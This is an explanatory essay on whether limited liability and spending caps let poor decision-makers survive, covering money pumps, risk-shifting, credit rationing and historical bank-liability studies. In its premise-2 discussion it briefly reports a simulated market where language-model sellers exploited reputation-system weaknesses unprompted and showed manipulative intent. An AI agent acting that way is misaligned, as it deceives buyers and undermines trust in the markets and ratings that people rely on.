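# Limited liability, capped losses and the selection of prudent decision-makers

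## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Limited liability is a rule of company law under which the owners of a firm can lose only the money they put into it. Bankruptcy law does something similar for individuals by cancelling debts they cannot pay. People who delegate decisions also set limits. A bank gives a trader a maximum position, and the user of a software agent tells it how much it may spend. All of these are caps, or upper bounds on the loss one party can suffer from a decision or series of decisions. Under a legal cap, someone else, usually a creditor, bears the excess loss (the part beyond the cap). A principal's cap, set by the person or firm delegating the task, usually stops the spending before there is any excess.

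According to an old argument in economics, markets weed out people and firms who decide badly, because they lose money until they fail or someone replaces them. If losses drive that process, a cap on losses might slow it by letting an agent with disorderly preferences, whom others can exploit, stay in business longer. Separately, a cap gives even an agent with perfectly orderly preferences a reason to take more risk, since someone else pays for the worst outcomes.

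A small firm might use a software agent to buy its office services, with a limit of $200 a month. Suppose the agent is choosing among three courier contracts at the same price. A is the fastest and least reliable, C is the slowest and most reliable, and B is in between. The agent ignores small differences in reliability, so it prefers A to B and B to C because they are faster. But the difference in reliability between A and C is too large to ignore, so it prefers C to A.

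A seller who notices this can make money from it. The agent starts with A. The seller offers C in exchange, and the agent accepts. The seller then offers B for C, and the agent accepts again. Finally the seller offers A for B, with a $2 switching fee. The agent prefers A to B by more than $2, so it pays. It now holds the contract it started with, and the firm is $2 poorer. Thirty rounds cost $60. A hundred rounds cost $200, at which point the limit blocks the next fee. With no limit, a thousand rounds would have cost $2,000. (The limit renews each month, so a seller who exhausts it every time still collects $2,400 a year.)

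Philosophers and economists call such a series of trades a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) traces the example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In his retelling, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three swaps between job offers. The professor ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

### Coherence and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of orderly preference. It assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome an agent might care about. An option's score is the sum of u(o) × p(o) over all outcomes, where u(o) is the utility of outcome o and p(o) is its probability under that option. An agent is coherent if it chooses as if it were maximising this score with one consistent set of utilities, even if it never calculates the score.

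Suppose a contract saves $100 with probability 0.9 and costs $500 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is $90 − $50 = $40. An agent whose utility equals its gain in dollars will take the contract over a sure $30. An agent that gives a $500 loss extra weight may take the $30. Both agents are coherent, because expected utility theory does not specify what an agent should want or how much it should fear a loss.

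The courier agent fails the test because no set of numbers fits its choices. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and that is impossible. Its preferences violate transitivity. Gustafsson sets out how the theory follows, for options with finitely many outcomes, from transitivity and three other axioms. These are completeness (the agent can rank any two options), independence (roughly, mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse their order) and continuity (very small probabilities do not carry unlimited weight).

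There is some evidence that software buyers would have this kind of trouble. Developers increasingly have an agent get estimates from a large language model of what the agent's user would pay for items, fit a utility function to those estimates, and act on that function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates were consistent with one another. If the estimates are $50 for one chair and $40 for another, the estimate for swapping the second for the first should be $10. They concluded that a single utility function cannot faithfully summarise the estimates.

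That could still be noise around a sound ranking, which would be hard for a seller to exploit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether a single ranking with independent noise can explain models' choices and finds that it cannot. Under such a ranking, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C would pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. Violations of this rule were statistically significant for every combination of model and dataset. But a model can violate the rule without its preferences forming a cycle, so the result shows structured inconsistency without showing that a seller could run the courier scheme on these models.

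### What selection needs

Selection here means the process by which policies that lose more become rarer. A policy is the rule by which an agent decides, not the agent, firm or owner that follows it. Selection requires that policies differ, that losses vary with those differences, and that something makes the losing policies less common.

Alchian (1950) gave the classic statement of the selection argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Firms that make profits survive and "those who suffer losses disappear", whether the result came from reasoning or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with gasoline stations on only one of them. Before long the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight they never had. The travellers don't need to be clever, but at least one must have taken the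 right road. Likewise, Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that selection among firms can work only on behaviour already present in the economy.

Luck makes the second condition harder to meet. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long-lived firm may also have survived by luck. Losses from a bad policy stand out from chance variation only if they are large or regular enough, and those from a money pump are about as regular as possible, since it takes a sure $2 every round.

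The third condition, that losing policies become rarer, can be met in several ways. Blume and Easley describe how a firm's repeated losses use up its retained earnings and how investors stop supplying it with capital. Alchian added that firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common. An employer can dismiss an employee, and the owner of a software agent can replace it or rewrite its instructions.

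None of this guarantees that selection favours coherence. Blume and Easley review models in which traders with irrational rules drive out traders with rational ones, because survival depends on how fast wealth grows and a rational rule need not maximise that growth. *Weird Things About Money*, an online essay, gives a simple example. An investment triples the stake half the time and loses all of it the other half. An agent that maximises expected money puts in everything, every round. After ten rounds its expected wealth is about 58 times its starting wealth, but the chance that it has anything left is 1 in 1,024. A more cautious bettor who stakes a quarter of its wealth each time will almost certainly outlast it. Both agents are coherent. Selection removes agents that suffer loss or ruin, so it removes incoherent agents only to the extent that incoherence causes those outcomes.

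### Limited liability and moral hazard

Suppose shareholders put $100,000 into a company, the company borrows more, and it then loses $150,000. Under limited liability, the shareholders lose their $100,000 and the lenders bear the other $50,000. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss. One form is risk-shifting, in which people choose a riskier option because they keep the gains while others bear the worst losses.

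Adam Smith is the usual early authority. In the private partnerships of his day, each partner was liable for the firm's debts with his whole fortune, while a shareholder in a joint-stock company risked only his share. The directors of such companies managed other people's money, and Smith did not expect them to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners. He concluded that "negligence and profusion" must always prevail. The remark dates from the third edition of *The Wealth of Nations*, published at the end of 1784; Standard Ebooks' *Editor’s Introduction* lists the section that contains it among that edition's additions. Kay (2015), in *Limited liability led to limited care for other people’s money*, gives the customary but wrong date of 1776, the year the book first appeared.

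Smith's remark also has less to do with capped losses than people tend to assume, because his complaint was about managers, who would have been handling other people's money even if every shareholder had faced unlimited liability. He observed separately that the cap attracted many investors who would never have risked their fortunes in a partnership. Kay notes that the railways' huge capital needs later helped lead to the wider use of limited liability.

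### The argument in five steps

With these pieces in place, the argument that caps protect bad decision-makers runs as follows.

1. Incoherent policies are exploitable: an agent that follows one will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. Someone does exploit them.
3. The resulting losses make those policies rarer.
4. A cap shrinks the losses that the agent, or whoever answers for it, actually feels.
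5. So a cap lets incoherent policies persist for longer than they otherwise would.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about the first premise. An obvious reply to the courier story is that the agent should have seen where the trades were leading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) work through this possibility in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance and reasons backward from the last. At the third offer, it would pay $2 to turn B into A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A minus $2, which it likes less than C, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer would then leave it with C, which it prefers to A, so it makes only that trade and pays nothing.

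The Upfront Money Pump puts the payment first. The agent holds A, and the seller makes three offers in turn: pay $2 and keep A, swap A for B, and swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. At the third offer the agent would take C. At the second it is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first it is choosing between A minus $2 and B, and it prefers A minus $2. Foresight therefore leads it to pay to keep something it already had. The agent only has to trust itself to choose rationally at points it could reach by rational choices, which is a weaker assumption than earlier schemes of this kind needed.

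A longer version of the sequence takes more than a million dollars from an agent in a single payment, if each preference holds despite a one-cent price difference and the agent can pay that much. Under a $200 limit, the agent would have to refuse every offer above $200, so the scheme could take at most $200.

Money-pump arguments also target preferences that are not cyclic. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that people who prefer known odds to unknown ones, as in Daniel Ellsberg's famous examples, will also give up for no gain something they could simply have kept. This preference is common and can look reasonable, so if the argument is right, premise 1 covers much more than unusual preferences among couriers.

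An agent can also avoid the pump by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, which lets it keep A and its money. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness and questions whether being exploitable proves an agent irrational. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects each as a defence of incoherent preferences. If the agent follows its plan while preferring, all things considered, to drop it, it is choosing against its own preferences. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the old ones were the problem. If it comes to care about not being pumped for its own sake, it is letting a sunk cost decide, because by the later trades it can no longer keep A for free.

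These are good replies if the question is whether incoherent preferences can be rational, as it is for Gustafsson. Selection, however, depends on whether the agent loses money. A courier agent with a crude added rule, "never pay to get back a contract you have already held", would escape the original pump. The rule may be irrational by Gustafsson's standards, but the firm would still keep its $2 and would suffer no market penalty for the flaw in its reasoning. Resoluteness is therefore quite a strong objection to premise 1 as the selection argument uses it, even though it is a weak defence of incoherent preferences.

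In *The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation*, Cubitt and Sugden (1998) modelled a population whose members revise their rules of behaviour by copying one another. They found that the preferences this process favours need not satisfy transitivity or independence. In later work, they formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and showed that behaviour can be invulnerable without passing up opportunities for gain, even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. Being exploitable is therefore different from being incoherent. The five-step argument is safest if "exploitable" replaces "incoherent" in its first and last lines, which makes premise 1 true by definition.

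Premise 2 is an empirical claim. A cycle costs nothing until somebody finds it, and a $2 fee may not justify the effort of finding it. Automated sellers could reduce that effort. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports a simulated market in which sellers run by language models exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being instructed to. Probes of the sellers' reasoning detected an intent to manipulate in about 43% of cases for one weakness, the early rounds before buyers' feedback reflects a seller's conduct. The sellers mostly ignored weaknesses that offered little gain. Because they exploited a rating system rather than a buyer's inconsistent preferences, the result makes premise 2 more plausible for software markets but doesn't settle it.

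Caps mainly affect premises 3 and 4. *Weird Things About Money* observes that money-pump arguments tend to assume an agent with unlimited funds, whereas real debts become uncollectible when the debtor goes bankrupt, dies or disappears. Premise 4 holds only when losses would otherwise reach the cap. If the seller manages thirty rounds a month, the firm loses $60 with or without its $200 limit. When losses would exceed the cap, a bad policy and a much worse one can cost the same. Whether that protects either policy depends on premise 3, particularly on whether the size of the loss determines which agents are replaced. A firm that reads its purchase log and replaces any agent that pays to end up where it started would replace this one after the first $2, whatever the limit.

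## Why capped losses make risk attractive

A cap on losses can also change what a coherent agent chooses. Suppose a company owes its lenders 80, due in a year (all figures in this example are in thousands of dollars). If the company is then worth more than 80, the lenders take 80 and the owner keeps the rest. If it is worth less, the lenders take everything and the owner, who has limited liability, owes nothing more. Let V be the company's value when the debt is due and D the amount it owes. The owner then gets max(V − D, 0) and the lenders get min(V, D).

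The owner can choose between two projects. The safe one will make the company worth 100. The risky one will make it worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability.

| | Safe project | Risky project succeeds | Risky project fails | Risky project on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's value | 100 | 160 | 20 | 90 |
| Lenders' share | 80 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Owner's share | 20 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

The risky project makes the company worth 10 less on average, but it doubles the owner's expected payoff. An owner who was liable for all the company's debts would have to pay another 60 if the project failed. The risky project would then be worth only 10 to the owner on average, so the safe one would be the better choice. Under limited liability, the lenders bear that 60 as an excess loss.

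The owner would accept much worse odds than these. The risky project is worth more than 20 to the owner whenever its chance of success is above one in four, even though at one in four the company would be worth only 55 on average. But if the company owed less than 40, the owner would do better with the safe project.

### The owner's payoff as an option

A call option is the right to buy an asset later at a fixed price. The holder buys if the asset is then worth more than that price and otherwise lets the option expire. *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes the shareholders of an indebted company as holding such an option, since they can buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt. The economist Robert Merton, interviewed in CFA Magazine's *Model Mind* (2004), called the two structures isomorphic, meaning they have the same mathematical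 form.

An option becomes more valuable when the underlying asset becomes more variable, because the holder gains from better outcomes and can ignore how bad the worse ones are. The payoff is convex because it is flat until V reaches D and then rises dollar for dollar. Spreading the outcomes further apart around the same average never lowers the average payoff, and raises it if the spread reaches both sides of D. Suppose the risky project left the company worth 40 instead of 20 when it failed. The company would then be worth 100 on average under either project, but the owner would still expect 40 from the risky one, while the lenders would expect 60 from it, compared with 80 from the other project.

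The cap on losses gives the owner a reason to gamble. It gives no reason to accept a sure loss, because the owner's payoff never goes down when the company's value goes up. The cap therefore can't explain why the courier agent pays $2 to get back the contract it started with.

*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) notes that limited liability has the same effect as applying a convex transformation to a person's utility function, so someone who dislikes risk can behave as if they liked it. Whether the owner does so depends on how much they dislike risk. An owner with no other wealth and a utility equal to the square root of the payoff would find the two projects equally attractive, and a more cautious owner would choose the safe one.

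### Choosing the project after borrowing

Before Britain made limited liability generally available in 1855, opponents warned that it would lead to excessive speculation and make credit harder to get, according to *Limited Liability* (Carney 1998). Jensen and Meckling's analysis connects these predictions, since lenders withhold credit when they expect the owner to gamble with it. They compare a heavily indebted owner to a poker player who has borrowed money at a fixed interest rate and is liable for only a very small stake. They point out that nobody will lend $100 million to a company in which the entrepreneur has invested $10,000.

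In their model the owner borrows first and picks the project afterwards. If the lenders in the example expect the safe project, they will lend 80 in return for a promise of 80, ignoring interest. If the owner then switches to the risky project, the lenders' claim is worth only 50, so they lose 30. The owner gains 20 of that, and the other 10 is lost to both because the risky project is worth less than the safe one.

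Lenders who see this coming will pay only 50 for the same promise. The owner then has 50 in cash and a stake worth 40, for a total of 90. An owner whom the lenders could trust to choose the safe project would have had 80 in cash and a stake worth 20, for a total of 100. So the owner ends up paying for the temptation. Carney reports general agreement that creditors who deal with a company by contract pass the cost of limited liability back to it in this way. (Accident victims never negotiate terms, so they cannot.)

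A fair price protects the lenders but does not make the project safer. Once the owner has the 50, the risky project is still worth 40 to the owner and the safe one 20. The lower price does, however, give the owner a reason to make a binding promise before borrowing. In this example, a guarantee that the company will choose the safe project is worth up to 10.

Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had worked through a similar numerical example but doubted that such conflicts mattered much in practice. They argued that an investment that raises a company's value by more than it costs generally also strengthens the company's ability to repay. Jensen and Meckling replied that how often the conflict arises is an empirical question. They also objected that Fama and Miller had left out projects that lower the company's total value but still benefit its owner, like the one in the table.

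Debt can also make an owner too cautious, a point Jensen and Meckling credit to Stewart Myers. Suppose a company is worth 20 and owes 80, and the owner could invest another 10 to raise its value to 50. The investment is worthwhile, but the lenders would get the entire gain, so the owner refuses. The same owner might still gamble with the company's remaining money, because limited liability leaves the lenders to bear the losses.

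Competition would not necessarily eliminate either problem. Jensen and Meckling observe that a firm bearing the costs of poorly supervised managers will survive if its competitors' costs are at least as high. The same applies when every company in an industry carries similar debts.

### Higher interest rates and riskier borrowers

*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) showed how lenders' attempts to deal with risky borrowers by charging them more can backfire. In the paper's model, a borrower takes a loan of B at interest rate r, puts up collateral worth C, and invests in a project that returns R. The bank cannot observe how risky the project is. The borrower's payoff is max(R − (1 + r)B, −C), so the borrower can lose at most the collateral.

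Suppose a borrower needs $100, has no collateral, and can choose between two projects. One returns $130 for certain. The other returns $150 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $75, which is less than the project costs. At 8% interest the borrower owes $108. The safe project leaves a profit of $22 and the risky one an average of $21, so the borrower chooses the safe one. At 15% the borrower owes $115. The safe project now leaves $15 and the risky one an average of $17.50, so the borrower chooses the risky one. The higher rate reduces the safe project's profit by the full $7 but the risky project's average profit by only $3.50, because the borrower pays the extra interest only if the project succeeds.

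Borrowers switch to the risky project at 10%. Just below that rate the bank collects almost $110, and just above it about $55 on average. No higher rate can make up the difference, since the risky project can never pay the bank more than $75 on average. A bank that runs short of money to lend will therefore turn some applicants away at 10% and still refuse them if they offer 15%. Stiglitz and Weiss set out to explain this practice, known as credit rationing.

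Higher rates can do similar damage even if no borrower changes projects. Suppose half the applicants have a project that returns $120 for certain, and the other half have one with an 80% chance of returning $150 and a 20% chance of returning nothing. Both return $120 on average. If the bank lends $100 to each at 15%, it collects $115 from the safe borrowers and an average of $92 from the risky ones, or $103.50 per loan. At 25% the safe borrowers would lose money, so they stop applying. The risky ones still expect a profit of $20, and the bank now collects an average of $100 per loan. It would have to charge more than 29% to collect $103.50 again.

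Economists call this worsening of the pool of applicants adverse selection. It is awkward for the general argument about markets and bad decisions, because the projects of the people who leave are as good on average as those of the people who stay. They drop out because they would have to pay the higher rate every time.

The result depends on which difference between projects the bank cannot see. In this example, the projects have the same average return but differ in risk. If they instead all paid the same amount on success and differed only in their chance of success, the borrowers with the worst chances would gain the least. If each borrower also had to put in some time or money, a higher interest rate would drive those borrowers out first, and the pool of borrowers would improve.

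Collateral seems a more direct remedy because it raises the cap on the borrower's losses. In the example with the $130 project, collateral of $20 would make the risky project worth only $7.50 to the borrower at 15% interest, compared with $15 for the safe one. In Stiglitz and Weiss's main model, more collateral improves the bank's return from any given borrower. But it also affects who applies. Wealthier people can post more collateral, and they may be more willing to take large risks, perhaps because past gambles made them wealthy. Beyond some point, requiring more collateral can leave the bank with a riskier set of borrowers.

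### Paying for care

Moral hazard also includes carelessness, and the size of the possible penalty matters here too. Suppose maintaining a machine carefully takes extra effort, for which a technician would want at least $1,000 a year. Care raises the chance of a year without a breakdown from 50% to 75%. His employer can see breakdowns but not how careful he was.

To make care worthwhile for the technician, the employer has to pay him at least $4,000 more after a good year than after a breakdown, because care costs him $1,000 in effort and raises his chance of the higher payment by only 25 percentage points. If the employer can fine him, it can pay him $2,000 after a good year and fine him $2,000 after a breakdown. A careful technician then receives $1,000 on average, which exactly covers his effort. If the employer cannot fine him, the best it can do is pay him $4,000 after a good year and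 nothing after a breakdown. A careful technician then receives $3,000 on average, which is $2,000 more than his effort costs him.

Economists call the extra $2,000 a rent, meaning pay beyond what it takes to get someone to do the job. If care costs c and raises the chance of a good outcome from p to q, an agent who cannot be fined must receive a rent of cp/(q − p). Each dollar the employer can take from him after a breakdown reduces the rent by a dollar, so in this example a technician with $2,000 to lose would need no rent.

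The rent also affects whether the employer asks for care. Care prevents one breakdown every four years on average, so it is worth its cost if a breakdown does more than $4,000 of damage. But an employer who has to pay $3,000 for care will want it only if a breakdown does more than $12,000 of damage. If the damage is between those two figures, the employer doesn't ask for proper maintenance, even though the technician would do it for less than it saves.

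*Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) surveys more general versions of this problem. In one, which it credits to Robert Innes, both parties are risk-neutral and better outcomes are stronger evidence of effort. The agent's pay cannot be negative, and the principal's payoff must never fall when the outcome improves. The best contract then pays the agent max(x − z, 0), where x is the outcome and z is a fixed amount that goes to the principal first.

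This is the same payoff as the indebted owner's. It motivates effort because the agent keeps everything above z, and for the same reason it would reward gambling if the agent could also choose how risky the work was. In Innes's setting the agent chooses only effort, so the problem does not come up. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo cite other work in which the agent chooses both and a contract that shares the outcome does better. An agent with a fixed fifth of the company in the first example would get 20 from the safe project and 18 on average from the risky one, so it would choose the safe one. But that agent would also keep only a fifth of what extra effort produced.

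### Gambles too small to reach the cap

An agent with capped losses should still refuse some bad bets. Suppose a trader can lose only what is in his account, and that by the time a bet is settled the balance is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. A bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $11 costs him 50 cents on average, before counting the cap. The cap helps him only if he loses while the account holds less than $11. This is rare and saves him little, so the cap is worth only about 3 cents on average, and he should refuse the bet.

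If both stakes are 100 times larger, he would lose $50 on average without the cap. But the cap saves him $300 on average, so the bet is attractive. It becomes attractive once the possible loss exceeds about $182. Below that figure, doubling the stakes doubles the average loss but quadruples the value of the cap, because the cap is twice as likely to matter and saves him twice as much when it does.

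Mu and colleagues proved a general version. If an agent maximises expected utility and does not like risk for its own sake, then under mild conditions it will reject any gamble with a negative average once the gamble is scaled down far enough, with or without limited liability. The proof requires some chance that the agent's wealth will be above the point where the cap takes effect, and zero probability that it will be exactly at that point.

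The conditions exclude the most dangerous case, an owner whose company is certain to be worth less than its debts. That owner has nothing left to lose and would accept an unfavorable bet of any size. The result also covers only a single gamble. A trader who can make the same small bet hundreds of times may in effect be deciding on one large bet, and the cap can make the series attractive even when a single small bet would not be.

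### Loan terms and future business

Lenders can restrict what a borrower does as well as charge for the risk. Jensen and Meckling describe loan agreements that limit dividends and further borrowing or require the company to keep enough working capital. To protect lenders completely, such terms would have to cover almost every aspect of the business, so the lenders would practically be running it. The terms would also stop the company from doing some sensible things. Since the owner ultimately pays for these protections through the price of the loan, the owner benefits from finding the cheapest arrangement that lenders will trust, such as accounts checked by an outside auditor.

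Owners can also agree to a higher cap. Carney notes that until the 1890s British industrial companies commonly issued shares on which much of the capital remained uncalled. If the company went into liquidation, its shareholders had to pay the rest.

Future business can make an owner cautious without any contract. Suppose the company in the first example has customers and a reputation that will be worth F to the owner if the company survives. The owner would lose this value in a bankruptcy and could not sell it to pay the debt. The safe project gives the owner 20 + F. The risky one gives 40 + F/2 on average, because the company survives only half the time. The owner therefore prefers the safe project if F is more than 40. A profit of 5 a year forever, discounted at 10%, would be enough, because it is worth 50.

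Lenders can create part of this value themselves. Stiglitz and Weiss mention their related work in which banks base later loans on how earlier ones turned out. A bank may then refuse to finance a better project than those it financed before, because the threat of refusal kept the borrower careful.

Managers may have more to lose than shareholders. Jensen and Meckling point out that if lenders can dismiss managers in a bankruptcy, managers have a reason to avoid bankruptcy even when shareholders would gain from the risk. That reason is stronger if they earn more than they could elsewhere or have skills useful mainly to this company. The technician's $2,000 rent would likewise give him a reason to avoid a breakdown if he would lose his job after one.

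This restraint tends to weaken when a company is in trouble. If customers start to leave and the value of future business falls from 50 to 30, the safe project is worth 50 to the owner and the risky one is worth 55. A previously careful owner now has a reason to gamble, even though the debt and the two projects are unchanged.

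## Whether people and banks with capped losses take more risk

The owner of an indebted company has a reason to gamble, but also a reason to be careful if the business has a future. Comparing companies is a poor way to find out which reason is usually stronger, because companies with heavy debts differ from others in many ways and lenders try to avoid reckless owners. Researchers therefore mostly either run experiments in which they decide who bears the losses, or compare bankers whom the law exposed to larger losses with similar bankers nearby.

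### Experiments with shared and one-sided losses

Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, ran a game with 112 students in Magdeburg, Germany. In each of ten rounds, each player had 150 cents, faced a possible loss of 100, and could spend up to 50 on precautions. Each cent spent cut the chance of the loss by two percentage points, so spending the full 50 removed it. In one version, players bore their own losses. In another, groups of four split their losses equally, so a player's own carelessness could cost them at most 25 cents a round.

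A player who bears the whole loss saves two cents on average for every cent spent, and should spend all 50. A player who bears a quarter of it saves only half a cent, so a selfish player should spend nothing. If all four players spend nothing, each ends the round with 50 cents, compared with 100 if all four spend the maximum.

The players spent 88% of the maximum when they bore their own losses and 57% when they shared them. Capping their losses made them less careful, but the drop was 31 percentage points, whereas self-interest alone would have produced a drop of 100.

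The difference grew over the rounds. When players shared losses, average spending fell by more than a cent a round, and the proportion who spent nothing rose from about 10% in the first round to 30% in the last. Spending held steady or rose slightly among players who bore their own losses. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer see a parallel in Grossman's 1992 study of American savings institutions. Institutions that had just joined the federal deposit insurance scheme took less risk than uninsured ones, but after about five years they took more.

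The players also spent less after the rest of their group had suffered heavy losses, which looks more like a refusal to keep paying for careless partners than like gradually learning to exploit the cap. Spending fell at about the same pace in a comparison game without chance, where each cent spent reduced the group's losses by two cents. A lender cannot respond to a reckless borrower by being reckless in turn, so some of the growth in the gap may be specific to groups whose members all insure one another.

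A later experiment removed the decision-maker's losses. Füllbrunn and Luhan (2019), in *Responsibility and Limited Liability in Decision Making for Others*, asked students how much of a €9 stake they would invest for each of six other participants, the clients. The investment had a two-in-three chance of failing, in which case the client lost the amount invested. If it succeeded, the client got that amount back plus a gain of 2.5 times as much. Each euro invested therefore earned about 17 cents on average.

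| Who gained and lost from the investment | Students | Average investment, out of €9 |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 140 | €4.53 |
| The clients alone | 140 | €3.87 |
| The clients and the student, on equal terms | 140 | €3.92 |
| The clients, with 5% of any gain going to the student | 105 | €6.85 |
| The clients, with 50% of any gain going to the student | 49 | €6.03 |

Students were more cautious with other people's money than with their own unless they could earn a bonus. Even a student who invested everything for all six clients could expect only €2.25 from the 5% bonus. On average, students with this bonus invested €1.57 more than they thought other people would invest for themselves.

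The jump from €3.87 to €6.85 overstates the cap's effect, because the students who invested €3.87 had no share of the gains either. A fairer baseline is the €4.50 or so that the 5% students invested when they shared gains and losses equally with their clients. Taking away their losses and giving them a share of the clients' gains raised their investment by about half.

With a 5% fee, the extra risk slightly benefited the clients. Each could expect to end up with €9.86, compared with €9.65 from the cautious students who had no bonus. With the 50% fee, clients lost an average of 25 cents on every euro invested, but the students still invested €6.03 of each client's €9. A student who did so could expect to earn about €15, while the six clients together could expect to lose about €9. Even then, the students showed some restraint, since investing the whole €9 would have paid them more.

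*An Experimental Analysis of Risk-Shifting Behavior* (Hernandez-Lagos, Povel and Sertsios, 2017) tested the effect of having a business to protect, using high-level managers in Santiago, Chile, rather than students. The managers shifted risk in a simple version of the task, but did so less when survival had a further value, like the value F of future business in the earlier example. Reputation, which was at stake in sessions that ended by revealing participants' performance, also reduced risk-shifting, and the two together eliminated it. Even a mild threat of embarrassment among peers may therefore restore some of the caution that capped losses remove.

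### Shareholders who could lose twice

Until 1933, shareholders in most US banks could lose more than they had invested. Under this rule, called double liability, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 lost the share if the bank failed and might also have to pay up to $100 towards the bank's debts. Under ordinary limited liability, or single liability, the owner can lose only the share. Senator Sherman, who helped design the national banking system of 1864, hoped that double liability would keep shareholders and directors out of "hazardous operations".

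The largest test of that hope comes from the Great Depression. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) collected records for about 4,200 state-chartered banks. They paired areas of six single-liability states with neighbouring areas of six double-liability states, such as Connecticut with Massachusetts and Alabama with Georgia. They kept each pair within one Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks handled the crisis differently, and compared only banks of similar size.

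A bank counted as distressed if, between the end of 1928 and early 1933, it closed permanently or temporarily, was taken over by another bank, or had to raise capital to replace losses. Just under 29% of double-liability banks met this definition, compared with about 37% of single-liability banks. Distress was therefore 8.4 percentage points, or 29%, more common under single liability, and it was more common in all eight pairs. If liability made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

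| Type of distress | Difference under single liability, in percentage points | Relative to double-liability banks |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent closure | +3.1 | 20% more |
| Acquisition by another bank | +5.9 | 69% more |
| Temporary closure | −0.9 | 27% fewer |
| Raising capital to replace losses | +0.7 | 33% more |

The two groups of states may have differed in other ways. National banks, which had federal charters, were under double liability everywhere, so how they fared gives some idea of how hard the Depression hit each state. Using them as a control raised the estimate to 10 percentage points but made it less certain (p = 0.105). Allowing for how strictly each state regulated its banks reduced the original estimate to 6.3 points. With only twelve states to compare, neither adjustment can be very precise.

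Risky bankers might also have chosen state charters to get single liability. Aldunate and colleagues tested this on banks with too little capital to qualify for a national charter. These banks had no real choice of charter, and the effect among them was at least as large.

Under double liability, shareholders paid the extra money only after the bank had failed, so it could not keep a struggling bank open the way additional capital could. If double liability prevented failures, it must have done so by changing how people behaved beforehand.

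Single-liability banks did not look riskier in 1928. They had similar ratios of debt to assets and of cash to deposits. They may have made worse loans than their balance sheets revealed, or started gambling after their first losses. The Federal Reserve's records of why banks closed suggest that loans were the main problem, because the additional permanent closures under single liability came mainly from borrowers who failed to repay on time. Heavy withdrawals contributed only about 30% as much.

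Double liability presumably works only if the people who make the loans stand to lose money themselves. Bank managers and directors in the 1920s usually held a lot of their own bank's shares, and in a summary of the study, Aldunate conjectures that double liability worked mainly by giving them more to lose. The rule might do much less for a modern bank with thousands of scattered shareholders who have little say over its lending.

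### Bankers with property in a wife's name

An earlier change in marriage law lets researchers study bank managers directly. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2019) examines New England banks between 1867 and 1880, whose presidents owned large blocks of shares with double liability. Under the old common law, a woman's property passed to her husband when she married, so he could lose it if his bank failed. From the 1840s, New England states began to let newly married women keep their own property. A president who married after his state's reform could lose his own fortune but not his wife's.

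States passed their reforms at different times, bankers married at different ages, and some remarried after a first wife died. Two presidents in the same state, running banks under the same rules, could therefore have quite different amounts to lose. These differences let the researchers allow for a president's state, his age and his age at first marriage, any of which might otherwise have explained his attitude to risk.

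Banks whose presidents had married after the reforms borrowed more relative to their capital and broke lending rules more often. They were also more likely to "evergreen" loans, which means renewing loans that borrowers cannot repay to avoid admitting the loss. During the depression of 1873–1878, these banks lost more capital and deposits. Koudijs and colleagues found that the effect was strongest among bankers whose wives came from relatively wealthy families, which is hard to explain if the bankers who married after the reforms were simply more reckless.

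Risky lending can be worthwhile if it finances good projects that a more cautious bank would refuse. The researchers looked for this benefit in a sample of about 1,000 manufacturers from the 1870 census. Steam power was new and expensive to install, and firms were more likely to use it in counties with more bank capital. But it made no difference whether that capital was in banks whose presidents had married before or after the reforms. By this one measure, the protected bankers' extra risks had no visible benefit for local industry.

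### Studies that point the other way

Other historical comparisons are less favourable to double liability. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that it reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. According to Aldunate and colleagues, his evidence from US states between 1892 and 1930 shows that banks in single-liability states failed more often than those in double-liability states in normal times, but less often in banking crises, particularly in 1930.

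Aldunate and colleagues find the opposite for the Depression. Their comparison is probably more reliable for those years, because it uses individual banks of similar size in neighbouring places, while Grossman's uses totals for whole states. But the wider evidence is inconclusive. Aldunate and colleagues also cite Mitchener (2005), which found no significant relation between liability and bank closures across US counties in 1929–1933, and Goodspeed (2019), which found that single-liability banks were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837 but not in calmer years.

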